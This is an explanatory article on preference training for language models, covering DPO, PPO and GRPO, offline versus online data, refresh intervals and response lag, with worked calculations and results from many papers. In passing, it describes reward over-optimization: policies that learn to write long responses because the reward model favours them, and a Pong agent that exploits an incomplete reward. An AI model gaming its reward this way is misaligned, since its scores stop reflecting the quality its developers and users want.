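# Preference training on a mix of fixed data, fresh data and responses from earlier model versions

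## How preference training works and where its data comes from

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgments about which of two responses is better. It comes after the model has learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. In a typical judgment, a person or another AI model compares two responses to the same prompt, such as two summaries of a long post, and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to write the kind of summary that was preferred. Developers use preference training for qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness or tone. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as a separate stage from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used when a program can check whether an answer is correct, as with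 math problems.

Developers can take the responses for preference training from an existing dataset, have the current model write them, or use responses that the model wrote earlier in training. Training changes the model, so stored responses gradually become less like what it would write now. Fresh responses avoid this, but generating them takes computing time, and each one has to be judged.

### From comparisons to a reward

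The policy is the model being trained. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives each possible action a probability. Here an action is a whole response. Given prompt $x$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ produces response $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). An update is one change to the weights.

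A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, the preferred one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. To get from pairs to a number that training can maximize, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

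where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference in reward matters. If it is 0, the choice is a coin toss; if it is 1, the first response wins about 73% of the time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who wins.

A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually start from a language model, replace its output with a single score, and minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. The labels are noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), researchers who compared summaries agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

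With a reward model in hand, the standard objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the reference model's, as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives two main reasons for the penalty. It keeps the responses varied, and it keeps the policy in the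 range where the reward model is valid. The second reason concerns the age of data, since a reward model is trained only on the kinds of responses that existed when people labeled its data.

### The DPO loss, with one pair worked by hand

Maximizing that objective takes a loop of writing responses, scoring them and updating. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the loop. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective has a known form:

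$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one pair:

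$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big),$$

where $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log-probability that response $y$ has gained relative to the reference model.

For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model might give the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −45, while the policy, partway through training, gives them −48 and −46. The preferred response has gained 2 relative to the reference model and the rejected one has lost 1, so the bracket is $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.3$. Since $\sigma(0.3) \approx 0.574$, the loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.554$. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model are identical, the bracket is 0 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so the policy has made some progress on this pair. The loss has fallen even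 though the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability, because the loss only measures change relative to the reference model.

Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and its strength is proportional to $\sigma$ of minus the bracket. This factor is about 0.43 in the example. It would be 0.95 if the policy had the pair badly wrong, with a bracket of −3. With a bracket of 6, it would be 0.0025, and more training on that pair would barely change the policy.

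This loss doesn't depend on where the two responses came from. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that this makes DPO attractive when another model wrote the responses. They also note as a weakness that no theorem establishes how much a lower DPO loss raises the expected reward. The DPO loss averages over whatever pairs the developers have, rather than over what the current policy writes, as the original objective does.

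Rafailov and colleagues recognized part of this problem. In their basic method, the reference model generates the response pairs. When developers reuse a public dataset and don't have the model that generated it, they first train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses, which narrows the mismatch.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains the policy in a loop, using scored responses that the policy itself has written. Besides the policy, the reward model and the reference model, it needs a fourth network, the value model, which estimates how much reward to expect from a given point in a response. The advantage is the difference between the actual and expected reward, and an update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. PPO usually makes several updates on one batch of responses, so it tracks the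 ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the version that wrote it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a loss that keeps these repeated updates safe by removing the incentive to push the ratio further out once it leaves a narrow band around 1. This ratio, called the importance weight, is also the usual starting point for correcting a loss when responses are older.

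Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model, which saves much memory and computing. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training a model on mathematics, but it works with any score, including one from a reward model. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and their average score is the baseline. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 1 and the advantages, in the plain form that Lanchantin and colleagues use, are 2, 0, 0 and −2. The update makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely.

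### One training step, and the age of a response

Training systems often keep two copies of the policy. Training updates the weights of one copy, called the learner. The other, called the generator, produces the training responses, often on separate machines and with software built for fast text generation. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for the learner and, in most runs, 8 for the generator.

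In each step of their preference training, the generator receives a batch of prompts from real users' conversations with ChatGPT and writes several responses to each. A reward model scores every response. DPO uses the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt as the preference pair, while GRPO uses the scores directly in the loss. The learner then computes the probabilities needed for the loss and updates its weights. This puts it one update ahead until the system copies the new weights to the generator.

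The system makes that copy every $s$ updates, and $s$ is called the refresh interval. Training is offline if the generator never receives new weights ($s = \infty$), semi-online if it receives them at intervals longer than one update, and online if it receives them after every update ($s = 1$). A response's lag is the number of updates between the version of the policy that generated it and the version being trained on it. If $s = 10$, the first batch after a copy has a lag of 0, the second has a lag of 1, and so on up to 9, after which the next copy resets the lag to 0.

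A response can come from the current version of the policy, with a lag of 0, or from an earlier version, with a lag of anywhere from one update to the whole length of the run. It can also come from static data, which consists of comparisons collected before training and not renewed. Lag is often undefined for static data, because no version of the policy wrote the responses. For example, the responses in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 60,000 prompts, come from a pool of other models.

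### Online is not the same as on-policy

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current policy and off-policy when they come from any other source, including an earlier version of the same model. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction and lists replayed responses from earlier policies as off-policy data. "Online" and "offline" instead describe whether new responses keep arriving during training.

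Online training can therefore be off-policy, and often is. One cause is that PPO reuses batches. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch with one update per pass, so the responses had a lag of 3 by the last pass. Another cause is that the generator may start on the next batch while the learner is still working through the current one. The responses then arrive at least one update late, even when the system copies the weights after every update. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes on-policy learning as a special case of online learning. Its definition of "online" is broader than the one above, since it covers any run that collects new responses from intermediate versions of the model, even once.

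Other papers depart further from these definitions, so comparing results across papers can easily mislead. The most consequential difference is in the use of "on-policy data". *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) uses the term for responses from the starting checkpoint as well as from the current policy, and notes in a footnote that the reinforcement-learning literature uses it differently. In its "on-policy DPO" runs, the starting checkpoint writes both responses in every pair. By the definitions here, that is offline training on the model's own early responses, and the lag grows with every update. Although these responses are not fresh, they come from a different source than UltraFeedback's original pairs, and that difference may well matter.

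The earlier papers use "online" and "offline" differently. For Ziegler and colleagues, the terms describe when people label responses for the reward model. Their "offline" policy still trains with PPO on its own new responses, and only the human judgments are old. Stiennon and colleagues use "offline" for alternating between sending large batches of comparisons to labelers and retraining on everything collected so far, which still renews the data, though slowly.

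### From live comparisons to fixed datasets and back

Preference training began with fresh data. Christiano and colleagues trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games while people compared clips, one or two seconds long, of the systems' current behavior. About 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. When the team instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on without end.

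Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, with a version of GPT-2. In their online runs, they retrained the reward model 19 times as new labels came in. This helped with summarization but made little difference to simpler style tasks. A bug in any one part stopped the whole system, and they often discovered poor labeling only after a run had ended, so they recommended collecting labels in batches instead. Stiennon and colleagues did so the next year. They also released 64,832 comparisons of summaries, which other groups could reuse.

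Companies with access to labelers kept collecting new data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a roughly weekly cycle at Anthropic, in which crowdworkers talked to the newest models and their choices were used in the next round of training. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta also collected comparisons over time as its chat models improved. This was also an early example of mixing fixed and fresh data. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta began with 1.5 million open-source comparison pairs and kept them in the mixture throughout.

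Most academic and open-source groups lacked the resources for this, so DPO suited them because it needs only a file of preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no text generation during training. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls that people took until about the fall to find data and settings that worked. Two openly released models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then prompted a lot of similar work, and training on a fixed public dataset became common practice.

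Fresh responses returned within about a year, now often judged by AI models. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) summarizes a method from Guo and colleagues (2024) in which the current policy writes two responses at each step, a second language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that comparison with the DPO loss. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) gives a recipe for a slower version, which runs DPO in rounds and adds new comparisons to the old ones each round. Both methods responded to evidence that a policy trained only on fixed comparisons is worse than it could be. The 2026 survey by Zhao and colleagues describes recent systems as combining offline supervision, online reinforcement learning and replay of earlier responses.

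## Why a fixed set of comparisons falls short

With a fixed dataset, the loss is computed only on the stored pairs, so it can keep falling as training moves the policy away from the responses in those pairs. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this mismatch between the policy and the data is the main limitation of standard DPO.

### Two policies with the same DPO loss

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset compares A with B, and people prefer A. Nobody has judged C. Training could end at either of these policies:

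| Response | Reference model | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The DPO loss depends on how much more likely A has become relative to B since the start of training. A is 1.25 times as likely as B under the reference model and four times as likely under both P and Q. The bracketed term in the loss is therefore $\beta \log(4/1.25)$ for both, and with $\beta = 0.1$ each has a loss of about 0.637.

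In use, policy P usually writes A, as expected from the data, but policy Q writes C three times out of four, and C might be excellent or terrible.

The KL divergence from the reference model does differ, at about 0.12 for P and 1.22 for Q. Estimating it takes fresh samples because it is an average over the policy's own responses. Most samples from Q are C, and each of those adds $\log(0.75/0.10) \approx 2.0$ to the average. The stored responses don't show this, since Q makes both A and B less likely than they were under the reference model. Fresh samples can therefore reveal the drift even without a judge, and judging them can also show whether C is a good response.

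DPO has no direct way to promote an excellent response C if the dataset contains only A and B. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai et al., 2025) proves that a DPO update leaves the probability of a response unchanged if the data don't cover it. But the theorem can only hold if an update on A and B has no side effects on C. In a neural network, all responses share the same weights, so the update can change C's probability too.

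Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) observed such side effects in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. In a small artificial problem with few prompts, offline training made the preferred responses more likely, as intended. With more prompts, both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely, and the probability shifted to responses outside the data. The researchers saw the same decline in both when they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on AlpacaFarm, a public preference dataset, but not when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, where the preferred responses became more likely. They think this is because the two responses in an UltraFeedback pair often come from models of different ability, which makes the responses easier to tell apart. Offline training can therefore shift probability toward unjudged responses,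 and the size of this risk depends on the model and the data.

### How much the dataset must cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) worked out what a dataset must contain for each kind of training to succeed. They assumed that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset, so coverage measures how much more likely a response could be under another policy than under the reference model.

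Global coverage is the stronger condition. It requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every possible policy $\pi$ and every response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

A policy could put all its probability on one response, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. In the example with A, B and C, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 10. For real text, a single response with a log-probability of −50, like the preferred one in the earlier DPO calculation, is enough to push it above $10^{21}$.

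Local coverage requires a bound, $C_{\text{loc}}$, on the same ratio, but only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. In the three-response example, no policy within a KL divergence of 0.12 can make any response more than about 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does.

Song and colleagues prove that offline contrastive methods such as DPO need global coverage, while online reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage. Let $J$ be the value of the standard objective (reward minus the KL penalty), $\pi^*$ the best policy, and $\varepsilon$ the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. For DPO, the learned reward is the one implied by the policy's own probabilities. The shortfalls are then at most

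$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{online}}) = O\big(C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

If global coverage fails, DPO has no guarantee. The proof uses a reference model that can produce two responses but never a third. A policy can fit the rewards of the first two almost perfectly and still put some probability on the third. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, so $J$ is minus infinity.

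Online training avoids this for two reasons. It measures the KL penalty on the policy's own fresh responses, and its reward model gives scores within fixed limits, say between $-R$ and $R$. The reference model is itself a candidate policy, with no KL penalty and an average reward of at least $-R$. The trained policy can earn at most $R$, so it can only beat the reference model if its penalty is no more than $2R$. This keeps its KL divergence below $2R/\beta$, and local coverage only has to hold within that distance. DPO's implied reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, has no upper limit, and DPO restrains the policy only on responses in the dataset. (Song and colleagues also propose a hybrid, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh, unjudged responses to the DPO loss.)

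These guarantees cover the worst case, which real models may not come close to. A language model gives almost no response a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite penalty is an idealization. The local constant can also be large, because a small KL divergence still allows a very rare response to become far more likely. Drift can also be useful, as in a case Song and colleagues describe where responses share features and DPO can correctly raise the probability of the best response even though it isn't in the dataset.

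### Five explanations for the gap

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most thorough early experiments on how far offline training falls behind in practice, and why. Their paper, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), uses four public datasets covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness, and side-by-side comparisons of chatbots from Chat Arena.

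They first trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then used it to relabel all the pairs and treated its choices as the truth. In the offline runs, the policy trained directly on these pairs. In the online runs, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged fresh responses from the policy, so online training had no extra information about what people prefer. Both kinds of run used policies with 770 million parameters and the same loss, IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between two responses toward a fixed target.

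Tang and colleagues measured each policy's win rate against a strong fixed opponent and compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Win rates rose and then fell in both kinds of run, because the policy eventually over-optimized an imperfect measure of quality. The online policies generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs. The margin was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

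**Data coverage.** An online run trains on responses from many versions of the policy, so its advantage might come from more varied data. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling them, and training a new policy on them offline. In their original order, the pairs would have reproduced the online run exactly. On most datasets, the shuffled pairs worked little better than ordinary offline training, so the policy needed both the same data and roughly the same order. Light shuffling did no harm, but more thorough shuffling lowered performance. On Chat Arena, however, the shuffled data nearly closed the gap with online training. These results don't contradict Song and colleagues, whose global condition concerns every possible response, not just those an online run produces.

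Offline training can fall short even when the stored responses are good. Tang and colleagues replaced the stored responses with pairs from the final online policies, which had high win rates. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly, and the result was far worse than the policies that had written the data.

A policy can judge a pair of responses by favoring the one whose probability has risen more relative to the reference model. The separate preference models were more accurate judges than the offline policies, at roughly 70–90% against a peak of about 70%. This difference doesn't seem to explain the gap between online and offline training, because online policies ranked the stored pairs no better than chance and still wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

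This may be because offline training lowered the probability of even the winning responses in the dataset, and lowered it more than online training did. A policy can still rank a pair correctly by making the winner less likely and the loser much less likely, which is how Q came to have the same loss as P.

DPO and IPO both lower the probability of rejected responses, so Tang and colleagues also tried a loss that only trains the model to imitate the better response in each pair. The online advantage remained on every dataset except Chat Arena. With this loss, though, offline training on the shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so data coverage explains much more of the advantage here.

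Increasing the policy's size to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between offline and online training only slowly. When offline training used the shuffled online data, however, it came much closer to online training as the models grew, on two of the three tasks tested. The evidence against data coverage as the explanation for the gap is therefore strongest for the 770-million-parameter models, which were small even in 2024, and it may be weaker for the larger models used today.

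Offline training did consistently benefit from data close to the starting model. Tang and colleagues built datasets from the starting model and from online policies after 800 and 4,000 updates. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked much better than pairs in which both came from later policies. A bigger difference between the two responses didn't help by itself. They attribute this pattern to responses close to the starting model being nearly on-policy at the beginning of training, which allows at least one sound step of improvement. They don't conclude that offline losses must do worse, since an offline algorithm with continually renewed data is effectively online.

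### When fresh responses matter most

Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh sampling helps a lot when the reference model rarely produces good responses, but hardly matters when it already produces them often.

The experiments used artificial goals whose true reward was known. One goal was to write very short responses, which the reference model seldom did, and another was to write responses of about average length, which it did all the time. Each PPO update used 64 responses, and each version of the policy generated between 64 and 256 responses before sampling again. The responses therefore always came from the current policy in the freshest runs, and from a policy up to three updates old in the stalest. For short responses, fresher data gave faster progress. For average-length responses, the lag made almost no difference, and the freshest runs of some algorithms were occasionally unstable.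 Fresher data helped most in a third setting, where the goal was short responses and the preference data also looked very different from the reference model's writing.

A dataset that never changes is much staler than data with a lag of 3, but comparing DPO on fixed pairs with DPO on fresh pairs gave the same pattern. Fresh pairs led to faster learning and a better final policy when the goal was short responses, but all methods did about equally well when the goal was average length. With AlpacaFarm's more realistic preferences, fresher data also produced higher rewards for both algorithms tested.

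Fresh sampling helps with distant goals because the policy can approach them in steps. Each version of the policy writes a few responses that are better than its usual ones, training makes these more common, and the next version starts from there. Zhao and colleagues point out that fresh comparisons can expose errors that fixed ones hide, but only among responses that the model produces. If the model never writes a good response to a prompt, its own samples contain no good example to learn from.

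### What later work changed

The online advantage has held up in newer experiments, including those of Lanchantin and colleagues, but the reasons for it are less settled. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) compared DPO on human-labeled pairs of summaries with DPO on new responses. For the new responses, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human labels, and ran DPO on the best and worst. This raised the win rate by roughly 10 to 12 points, whether they used all of the human data or only a small part. They call these runs online, although each collects new responses only once, at the start.

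Swamy and colleagues find this puzzling, because the reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the data it learned from. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the two approaches should produce equally good policies. They also don't think poor coverage explains everything, since their two kinds of run had the same form of KL control and still differed. They argue instead that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simpler task from limited data, and training against it restricts the search to policies that are good by a simple standard.

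If this account is right, the advantage should vanish when judging a response is as hard as writing one. In tests with two-word summaries, new responses added about one point at best. They added nothing when the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary, which a judge can't assess without knowing that summary. Both results fit the prediction, though they come from a single family of fairly small models.

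Another of their experiments supports the simpler idea that the policy drifts away from the responses in the fixed dataset. They built a dataset entirely from the starting model's own responses. Training on new samples from that model brought no real gain over offline DPO, but training on samples from the policy after a round of offline DPO did.

Some models do better when trained on static data than on their own responses. Sun, Li and colleagues trained five models with DPO on either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own, and the same AI judge labeled both (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM*, 2025). The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

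| Model | Before DPO | After static data | After own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B (before preference training) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Only Llama-3, the strongest model at the start, gained more from its own responses than from static data. Zephyr is the most informative case because the more useful kind of data changed after the first round. After a first round on static data, a second round on its own responses raised its score from 20.8 to 33.3, while more static data raised it only to 23.8. The differences for the three weakest models are small, and their scores are too low to be much of a guide to stronger models.

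Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak model first needs varied examples of what people like, and later needs high-quality ones. To check that this didn't just reflect who wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. These helped less than UltraFeedback in the first round and more in the second. They also propose having the judge compare the model's own responses with those in the dataset, then training on whichever source wins more often. This picked the better source in most cases, but it failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own responses. The finding fits with the limit on fresh sampling, since the judge can only choose between poor responses when the model writes poor ones.

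Tang and colleagues' result on data quality also needs qualifying, because quality can matter a great deal in offline training. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback prompts, each with five responses of different quality. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the preferred response from low quality to the best available raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best, changing the quality of the rejected one moved the score only between 33.6% and 36.5%. The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, since Tang and colleagues took both responses from the same distant policy, whereas Pan and colleagues varied one response at a time and used a much larger model.

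The quality of the preferred responses also affects how much fresh data can add. Pan and colleagues used the model's own responses as the rejected ones in 10% of the pairs. This raised the score by 4.9 points when the preferred responses were good and by 1.9 when they were poor. When they kept the preferred responses fixed and made every rejected response fresh, DPO did little better than imitating the preferred responses (37.6% against 35.8%). Fresh responses seem to help much less if they can never be the preferred ones.

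*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) poses the most direct challenge to the need for online data. On instruction following, they too found that online versions of DPO, GRPO and a third method did better, with win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline versions. They then closed this gap without collecting new responses, by replacing the reference model at regular intervals with a recent copy of the policy and limiting how far any single token's probability ratio could affect the update. They derive these changes from a theory of how people misjudge probabilities. The theory assumes that people misjudge the outputs of language models in the same way as gambles for money, but the experimental result does not depend on the theory.

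Their method works only if the starting model already assigns the stored responses a fairly high probability, token by token. A similar property helped offline training in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Developers can get such data cheaply by having the starting model write the responses itself. *OffSeeker* (2026) does this for a different kind of task, training agents that do research over many steps, where online training is especially expensive. The starting model makes several attempts at each task, and offline DPO then trains it on about 21,000 pairs of better and worse attempts.

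## How often to update the model that writes the responses

The refresh interval $s$, the number of updates between copying the learner to the generator, ranges from $s = 1$, where responses come from the current policy, to $s = \infty$, where the dataset is fixed. Long intervals are easier to organize because the generator can write many batches at once, and they require fewer rounds of labeling when people judge the responses. However, the responses are older when the learner trains on them.

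### From interval to average lag

Between copies the lag climbs from 0 to $s-1$, so its average is

$$\frac{0 + 1 + \dots + (s-1)}{s} = \frac{s-1}{2}.$$

The average lag is 2 updates at $s = 5$, 4.5 at $s = 10$ and 49.5 at $s = 100$. An offline run on the starting model's own responses counts as a single interval, so its average lag is about 750 if it lasts 1,500 updates. The formula assumes that the generator always uses its latest copy of the model and that the learner trains on each batch once. Queues between the generator and the learner, or repeated passes over a batch, add to the lag.

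Papers describe this dial in different ways. Lanchantin and colleagues use $s$ itself. Noukhovitch and colleagues, in *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), count the $N$ mini-batches that the generator writes before its next copy, which is the same number if each mini-batch gets one update. In *BPO*, Xu and colleagues count how many times a run collects and labels new responses. They call this count $F$ the annotation frequency, although it is a total for the whole run. If the run has $T$ updates, the interval is $T/F$, so $F = 1$ is offline training and $F = T$ is online. For their runs of 600 updates on summarization, the numbers work out like this:

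| Labeling phases ($F$) | Interval ($T/F$) | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 299.5 |
| 2 | 300 | 149.5 |
| 6 | 100 | 49.5 |
| 15 | 40 | 19.5 |
| 600 | 1 | 0 |

Going from one phase to two halves the average lag. Labeling at every single update can only remove the other half.

Lag is the number of updates, though, and doesn't measure how large they are. With a high learning rate or a weak KL penalty, a policy may move further in 10 updates than another policy does in 100. An interval that is safe in one paper is therefore only a rough guide for other training setups.

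### Longer intervals on math and on instruction following

Lanchantin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of update intervals. Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

The instruction-following runs used 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from the WildChat collection and lasted up to 1,500 updates, with the openly available Athene-RM-8B as the reward model. The other task was math, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than preference training. A program compared each final answer with the known one, and DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect response, each picked at random. Training skipped problems whose responses were all correct or all wrong.

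The math results are percentages of correct answers on three test sets, averaged over 50 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
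| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

On Math500, offline training achieved a little over half the gain of online training, and refreshing the generator every 100 updates recovered the rest. The three DPO runs with a refreshed generator differ by less than two points on Math500, with standard errors of a bit over one point. AMC23 is too noisy to rank them, with standard errors of around five points. So an average lag of about 50 updates did no visible harm on this task.

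Two versions of GPT-4 judged instruction following on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval scores are win rates in percent, corrected for length. Higher scores are better on both.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
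| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The paper's own table has its column headings in the wrong order, as a second table with some of the same numbers shows. With the headings corrected, and averaging over the judges, online DPO scores about 58% higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval and 44% higher on Arena-Hard. The paper gives 56.6% and 45.6%.)

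Both semi-online runs come much closer to online DPO than to offline DPO on most of these measures. The clear exception is $s = 10$ on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where it scores 43.0 against 50.4 for online training. This gap is well outside the margin of error, yet GPT-4-1106 scored the same two models almost equally. With both judges, refreshing every 10 updates did better than every 5 on AlpacaEval but worse on Arena-Hard. If lag caused these differences, $s = 5$ should fall between $s = 10$ and $s = 1$ throughout. Ordinary variation between training runs seems a likelier explanation, and the published error margins only cover variation in testing.

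With $s = 100$, instruction following was too unstable to use. This doesn't establish that preference tasks tolerate less lag than math, because much else differed. The instruction runs had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates were a full pass over the data, and the learner would have made about three passes between refreshes of the generator. Their KL coefficient $\beta$ was 0.01 instead of 0.1, so it constrained the policy much less. They also kept the reference model fixed, while the semi-online and online DPO runs on math refreshed it together with the generator. Lanchantin and colleagues attribute the instability to the combination of $s = 100$ and their settings, and don't claim a general limit.

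All of these results come from one base model, as the paper acknowledges. The judges were at least different models from the reward model used in training, so the gains can't come purely from fitting that reward model. But the gains were limited to the kind of task trained on. Online DPO on WildChat prompts lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on WildChat and math prompts together instead raised accuracy to 57.3%, with slightly better instruction following than training on WildChat alone.

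### How the runs went wrong

Training on fresh responses creates a feedback loop, since each update to the model changes the data used in later updates. Several of the failures in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs seem to result from such loops.

On math, online DPO with a fixed reference model was prone to collapse into very short responses, and its reward on held-out problems also fell. Faster training increased the risk. Early in training, the model's short responses were more often correct than its long ones, so the preferred response in a pair tended to be the shorter one. Training on such pairs makes short responses more common in the next batch, including ones too short to work out the answer. The researchers suspect that the model's tendency to write either very short or very long responses contributed a lot. When they refreshed the reference model, training stayed stable and responses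 slowly grew longer.

Instruction following had the opposite problem. The policy learned to write long responses because the reward model favored them. To deal with this, Lanchantin and colleagues chose which saved version of the policy to keep by its length-adjusted reward on about 470 held-out prompts. This doesn't stop responses from getting longer during training, but it avoids picking a version that scores well mainly because it is wordy.

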